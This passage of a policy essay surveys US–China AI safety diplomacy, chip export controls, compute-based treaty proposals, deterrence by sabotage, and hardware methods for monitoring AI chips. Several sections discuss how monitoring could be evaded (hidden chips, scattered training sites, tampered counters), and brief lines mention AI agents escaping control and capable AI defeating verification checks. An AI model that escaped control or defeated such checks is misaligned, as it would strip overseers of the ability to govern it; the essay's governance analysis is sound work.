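*AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), published on the day the Beijing summit opened, proposes much the same measures as the supporters of separate tracks, including more expert talks on frontier risks, better communication about major incidents, joint discussions of testing, and steps to reduce the danger from military AI. It does not propose loosening chip controls.

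Xiao's explanation of why such work is difficult is closer to the obstacle claim. Xiao argues that when Washington sees every AI advance as a gain for one country and a loss for the other, safety cooperation becomes politically hard just when it is most necessary. Xiao asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival in AI, and cites export controls as one sign of that attitude. On this view, the controls will affect how willing each side is to talk even if officials leave chips off the agenda.

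Xiao reports that unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts have continued quietly for several years, covering loss of control, cyber threats and biological risks. The talks continued while the chip controls were in force, which supports negotiating safety separately from chips. But the participants were scientists and policy experts, who could not commit their governments to anything.

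### Seeking limits from a position of strength

McGuire and Amodei also want to talk to China about safety, but while keeping the chip controls and closing their loopholes. McGuire told Mallaby that managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than keeping a large American lead. He does not expect Beijing to negotiate in good faith because, he says, it sees arms control as a tool Washington used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He still thinks rivals can cooperate where both benefit, and cites American help with locks for Soviet nuclear weapons.

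McGuire agrees with the supporters of separate tracks that officials should keep export controls out of the talks, but unlike them, he wants the talks to produce limits. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as seeking agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with modest constraints on American AI.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argues for both an AI slowdown and chip controls. He wants companies in democracies to accept common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones, with attention to verification. He thinks even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also wants Washington to block chip sales to China, withhold chip-making equipment,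 and act against smuggling and remote access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei summarises his position as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

The reasoning resembles Aschenbrenner's case for a "healthy lead". In a set of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic made the related argument that safety engagement with China would be most likely to succeed if democracies were clearly ahead. The company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from keeping them short of chips. This gives Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the argument, though it does not make the argument wrong. The state-run Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

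Pressure is easy to reverse, because Washington gives up no chips and can ease the controls later. But Beijing has little reason to accept limits it dislikes if the controls will stay in place whatever it does. McGuire responds that some agreements need no reward, since no government wants an AI model that makes biological weapons easy to build. Separate tracks could also produce those agreements, however. To obtain a limit that Beijing dislikes, Washington would have to promise to ease the pressure in return, and the policy would become a form of linkage.

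Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not agree to slow down if the deal leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should use the threat of throttling to encourage a deal that binds both countries. A threat avoids the problem that chips can't be recalled once they have shipped. But Beijing has to believe the threat, and it has to expect Washington to stop once Beijing complies.

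China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* summarises the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for this kind of economic pressure. The target must need the trade more than the country restricting it does, must have no good substitute, and must be able to accept the concession. Chips only partly meet these conditions. China needs Nvidia's technology, but the United States needs Chinese rare earths. Chinese companies also have some substitutes, namely Huawei's chips and smuggled ones. Beijing could probably accept a promise to do more testing, but a permanent limit on its most advanced models might hurt it more than any relief from the controls would help.

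China has means of retaliation besides rare earths. American data centres depend on many Chinese components, as Kyle Chan points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

### Loosening the controls first

Triolo thinks the controls are a cause of the race. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written for The Cairo Review in mid-2025, he traces the controls partly to researchers who wanted to limit compute so that nobody could misuse advanced AI. American officials then applied the idea almost entirely to China. He argues that this blocked progress on safety, because no rules can work worldwide without the Chinese government and companies, and that it also raised the risk of war. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to a decisive advance using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not.

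He would start with a regular channel between the governments. To build confidence, Washington could reduce some controls, such as those on hardware for inference (running a finished model). He would also include Chinese companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Washington would relax controls to try to change how Beijing interprets later proposals. Unlike linkage, this would not require a particular safety promise for each chip released.

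If the gesture failed, Washington could not recall the chips and would have no Chinese commitment to verify. The distinction between inference and training is also blurred, because developers now improve models partly by having them generate and grade large numbers of answers. The same chips also run AI agents, including any that escape control.

The H20 and H200 decisions of 2025 are only weak evidence against Triolo's argument, since the Trump administration was not seeking a safety agreement when it made them. But Beijing discouraged purchases of both chips, so access to them was evidently not enough to change the US–China relationship.

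Critics think the US would give up too much. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, warns that Washington may be sacrificing a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. A Brookings commentary quotes Jake Sullivan as saying of the H200 decision, "We are literally handing away our advantage." The commentary itself defends looser controls, but only if superintelligence is not imminent. That condition seemed less likely to hold by September 2026, when Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI was playing a growing role in building its successors.

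### Who gains by waiting

McGuire thinks delay hurts China. He told Mallaby that Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's, and that Huawei's own plans implied a 17-fold gap in two years. By 2027 or 2028, he said, China might not have enough compute to train a frontier model in a reasonable time unless the United States supplied it. If he is right, Washington would get better terms by waiting.

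Triolo expects the pressure on China to ease as its own chip production grows. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) suggests that Beijing already felt less urgency about the controls in May 2026, which may partly explain why they did not come up at the summit. In April DeepSeek announced a move to Huawei's chips, six days after Nvidia's chief executive had called such an outcome "horrible", according to the South China Morning Post. If Triolo is right, Washington should trade its chips soon, before they lose their bargaining value, and Beijing should wait.

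Both can be partly right, because China can make many more chips each year and still fall further behind. The relative gap matters most to a government that wants to win the race. Preventing a catastrophe depends more on when developers will have enough compute to build a dangerous model, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount they need. McGuire himself fears that a small open model on an ordinary computer could eventually have the most worrying capabilities. Waiting might therefore improve Washington's bargaining position on chips while making the spread of dangerous models harder to prevent.

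## Proposals for a treaty enforced through computing power

Washington decides who may buy its chips, whether it trades them or withholds them. A treaty enforced through computing power would put both American and Chinese chips under common rules, and a developer in either country that refused safety checks could lose the computing power it needs. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several versions, but they disagree about what the treaty should forbid and whether China would help write it.

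### A treaty that waits for danger

In May 2025, just after the Geneva talks cut tariffs, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post urged Trump and Xi to sign a conditional AI safety treaty while they were talking again. Its restrictions would take effect only when AI models came close to being able to cause a global disaster, for example by escaping human control. A worldwide network of AI safety institutes would judge whether a model was safe. The existing network does not include China, which would have to join. Governments would use their control of compute to make developers cooperate "on equal terms", unlike today's one-sided export controls.

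The condition lets governments that disagree about timing sign the same text. A government that expects dangerous AI in three years gets some protection, while one that expects it in ten gives up nothing for now. But the limits would start to apply just when a country believed it was about to build something very powerful. The institutes would then have to tell the leading country to stop, and its rival's institute would take part in that decision.

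The institutes might also notice the danger too late. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), an academic case for the conditional treaty, therefore uses compute as a first filter. The institutes would set a compute threshold, and any model trained with more would need audits, including tests by evaluators with access to the model's inner workings.

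### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement, both modelled on nuclear policy. The agency would set safety standards, check that countries follow them and help share AI's benefits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. This follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not meet IAEA safeguards.

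Withholding chips would put lasting pressure on a country because chips age quickly, so a stockpile soon loses its value. The agreement would not affect ordinary electronics, since fewer than one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip. It could begin with a registry based on reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits and security features on the chips would follow, and members would withhold chips to enforce the safety standards only after those steps.

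This would make linkage a standing rule for China. A country that proved it was regulating its developers could buy chips, an option the controls in force in 2024 did not offer. But Belfield thought an agency made up of US allies was more likely than one that included China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger about the chip controls and American fear of espionage. Beijing would then have to meet standards written by its rivals. Belfield accepted that critics could call the scheme unfair, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing countries into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not.

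*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes that the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate the agency together, which would avoid part of this problem. Either version could take a long time. The IAEA did not agree on its model inspection rules until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

### A draft ban on large training runs

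The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a US non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. It does not want to wait for a triggering event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the institute, contains a full draft treaty. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council, and each would have a veto. The main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

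| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Illegal |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Illegal |
| Keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site | Illegal |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would have banned it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable or makes the limits harder to check.

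Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft treaty the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets and AI companies would lose money. They think a 10% chance of extinction would justify accepting all three, but concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to the treaty. The draft suits governments that consider a race worse than falling behind.

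A limit on each training run would at least treat China better than a freeze on the number of chips. China already has far more compute than it needs for a run of 10²⁴ operations, so the larger American stock would no longer let US developers train larger models. American companies could still run many more copies of existing models.

The draft has a gap in how it handles those existing models. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop training before anyone had produced a dangerous model, because governments would otherwise have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Five months after they published the draft, Anthropic announced Mythos, and a ban on new training would not have removed it.

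### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a treaty to halt AI development would be "toothless" without a way to verify compliance. Each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and so continue too, and militaries want the capabilities that a halt would forbid. The three expect governments to hold back instead for fear that rivals would disable any AI project meant to gain overwhelming power. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation between the AI powers.

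A rival would begin by spying on the developer. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or slow the chips, and later launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. If that failed, it could fire missiles at the site or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a country could protect itself with underground data centres, which would take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones.

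Their scheme would still need some of the same measures as a treaty. A government would have to distinguish a project aimed at superintelligence from a data centre that runs chatbots, and it could use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend placing large data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, and building off-switches that several countries jointly control.

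Sabotage could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could make secret sabotage impossible, which would leave missiles as the only credible threat. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can damage it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also note that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which helps hide sabotage. This could undermine deterrence, because an attack has to be noticed to deter anyone. A government whose training run fails by accident might also retaliate against a rival that did nothing.

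### Why large training runs need large sites

All the treaty proposals rely on the fact that training a powerful model takes more chips than a developer can easily hide. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40% of that speed. Ten thousand chips would then perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips would reach that level in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, while one hundred chips would need about eight years.

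*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how visible a site is at different sizes. The table combines its findings with the same calculation.

| H100 chips | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 1 MW | Coolers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
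| 100 | 8 years | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test of satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but that single public test is the main evidence that satellites can find sites of about 10,000 chips.

The same arithmetic explains the draft agreement's limit of 16 chips. Running at 40% of full speed, 16 chips would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which training becomes illegal. They could reach 10²² in 18 days, so an owner could still carry out small runs without the required approval. Other proposals would ban only training above 10²⁷ operations. Ten thousand chips would take eight years to reach that level, so the limit would be much easier to police, but it would allow models trained with 250 times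 as much compute as DeepSeek's R1.

An enforcement agency would have to stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, register every new chip and find the chips that owners had hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Epoch AI, whose data they cite, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. If a government were hiding chips, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had taken enough compute into China to equal 66 sites of 10,000 H100s each.

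### Registries, location checks, meters and inspections

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling chips by how ready each was in April 2026. The methods that could prove the most about a training run were generally the least developed.

| Method | What it can prove | Does it exist? | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who is responsible for each chip | Possible soon with present technology | The size of each owner's stock |
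| Location check | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Yes, in limited use | The sites of important data centres |
| On-chip meter | How many operations a chip has performed | No, it needs years of development | When and how heavily a developer is training |
| Training record | That a declared training run produced a particular model | No, only early research | The model and its training data |
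| Inspection | That the declared chips are present and unaltered | Yes | Equipment, layout and perhaps software |

A registry would track each chip from the factory until its owner destroyed it. If a chip disappeared, the last registered holder would have to explain why. New chips are fairly easy to register because so few factories make them, but for older chips the registry would depend heavily on what owners declared.

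To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out mainland China. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It would also expose dummy servers like those a US inspector saw in Southeast Asia, because they have no chip to reply. But it cannot show who is using a chip or for what.

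An on-chip meter would come closer to measuring what a treaty limits. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner might be able to tamper with them. A more secure meter would sit in a sealed enclosure that destroys its secret codes if anyone opens it. Some designs would also stop the chip unless its owner kept renewing a licence. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common.

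*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that such hardware could help assure a country that a rival's AI will not undermine its nuclear deterrent. Giving that assurance would be far harder than counting operations, because somebody would first have to specify which AI work threatens a deterrent.

To create a training record, a developer would save copies of the model at intervals and list the data used to train it. Inspectors could then repeat short parts of the training and check whether they got the same result. To do this, they would need the model, which its owner wants to protect. One suggested solution is to repeat the work on computers that both sides trust, but researchers have not yet developed a method that is both secure and efficient.

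Inspectors could start visiting data centres now, and they would not need to check every chip. If the owner of 10,000 chips had altered 100 of them, inspectors who tested 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Belfield suggests limiting visits to random checks like this, partly to protect trade secrets. Concern about trade secrets has blocked inspections before. In the 1990s it led American drug companies to lobby against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons.

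AI might eventually reduce this conflict between checking and secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI inspector that examines a developer's code and reports only whether it breaks the rules. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to design checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

### What the chip controls have built

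The US export controls have already created some of the legal tools a treaty would need. Washington has defined which chips matter, and it can require licences to sell them and question data centres about their customers. Belfield calls the controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime".

They have also given companies a reason to track their products. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips when US officials carry out checks. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that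 Nvidia also plans to visit sites after delivery.

That is only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Still, the company is now deploying a tool that treaty proposals had long treated as a future project, and it is making the tool compulsory because of the contest with China.

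### How the controls make a treaty harder

The same history makes tracking look like espionage. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to an Nvidia-run service, and Nvidia uses it to help American inspectors. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). Nvidia's security chief replied that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor.

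That December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in (PC Gamer, *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*). Customers install the software themselves, so it is not a secret backdoor, but Chinese officials might still distrust it. In November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, who is promoting a chip-tracking law, said Nvidia had privately admitted that it could build location tracking into its chips, according to the Israeli news site ynet.

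A treaty would need a system that covered American chips too and reported to both governments or to an agency they both trusted. Because the United States has most of the world's AI compute, most inspectors under a treaty on equal terms would probably go to American data centres. So far Washington has built a system for watching other countries' chips, and US companies that accept that system may still object to foreign inspectors in their own buildings.

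The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which weakens the threat to cut off supply. If Ansari's figures are right, secure meters would not be common until 2031 at the earliest, and by then many Chinese data centres may contain few Nvidia chips. Huawei would have to build its own meters, and American experts would want proof that those meters contained no hidden way around the rules.

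Monitoring would still be possible with a second supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because such factories are too large and complex. Inspectors could therefore count Chinese chips as they left the factory, but only if Beijing let them in. While China depended on foreign chips, the United States and a few allies could have imposed a registry on most of China's supply without Beijing's agreement. As that dependence falls, a treaty has to be a bargain between equals, which is closer to the approach advocated in the South China Morning Post article but harder to achieve.

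### Better algorithms and scattered chips

The most serious objection to a compute limit is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years it would have fallen by a factor of 81, so a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²³. One hundred H100s could train it in 36 days, and they would fit in a container that satellites would not detect.

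Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own.

One response is to lower the limit as algorithms improve. Aguirre's agency could do this, and the draft agreement would let the head of its technical body change the limits for 30 days in an emergency without waiting for Washington and Beijing. But a lower limit would bring many more companies and universities under the rules, and inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

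Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that produces better algorithms. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. That reasoning has since weakened because AI now does a growing part of the work of developing new AI. A government could learn less from interviewing scientists if AI systems in a data centre did much of the research.

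Developers can also spread a training run across many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the method is improving quickly.

A complete chip registry would answer this objection better, because it would show that ten thousand chips were missing even if they were spread across a hundred containers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centres for much the same reason. The draft agreement also counts chips in different places as one cluster if their owner links them to work together. Scattering chips therefore hides them from satellites much more easily than from a registry,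 although smuggled chips could evade both.

A developer can also avoid large training runs by using distillation or by giving a finished model more computing time for each answer. The draft's limit on further training would cover some of this, but not the extra computing time. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.
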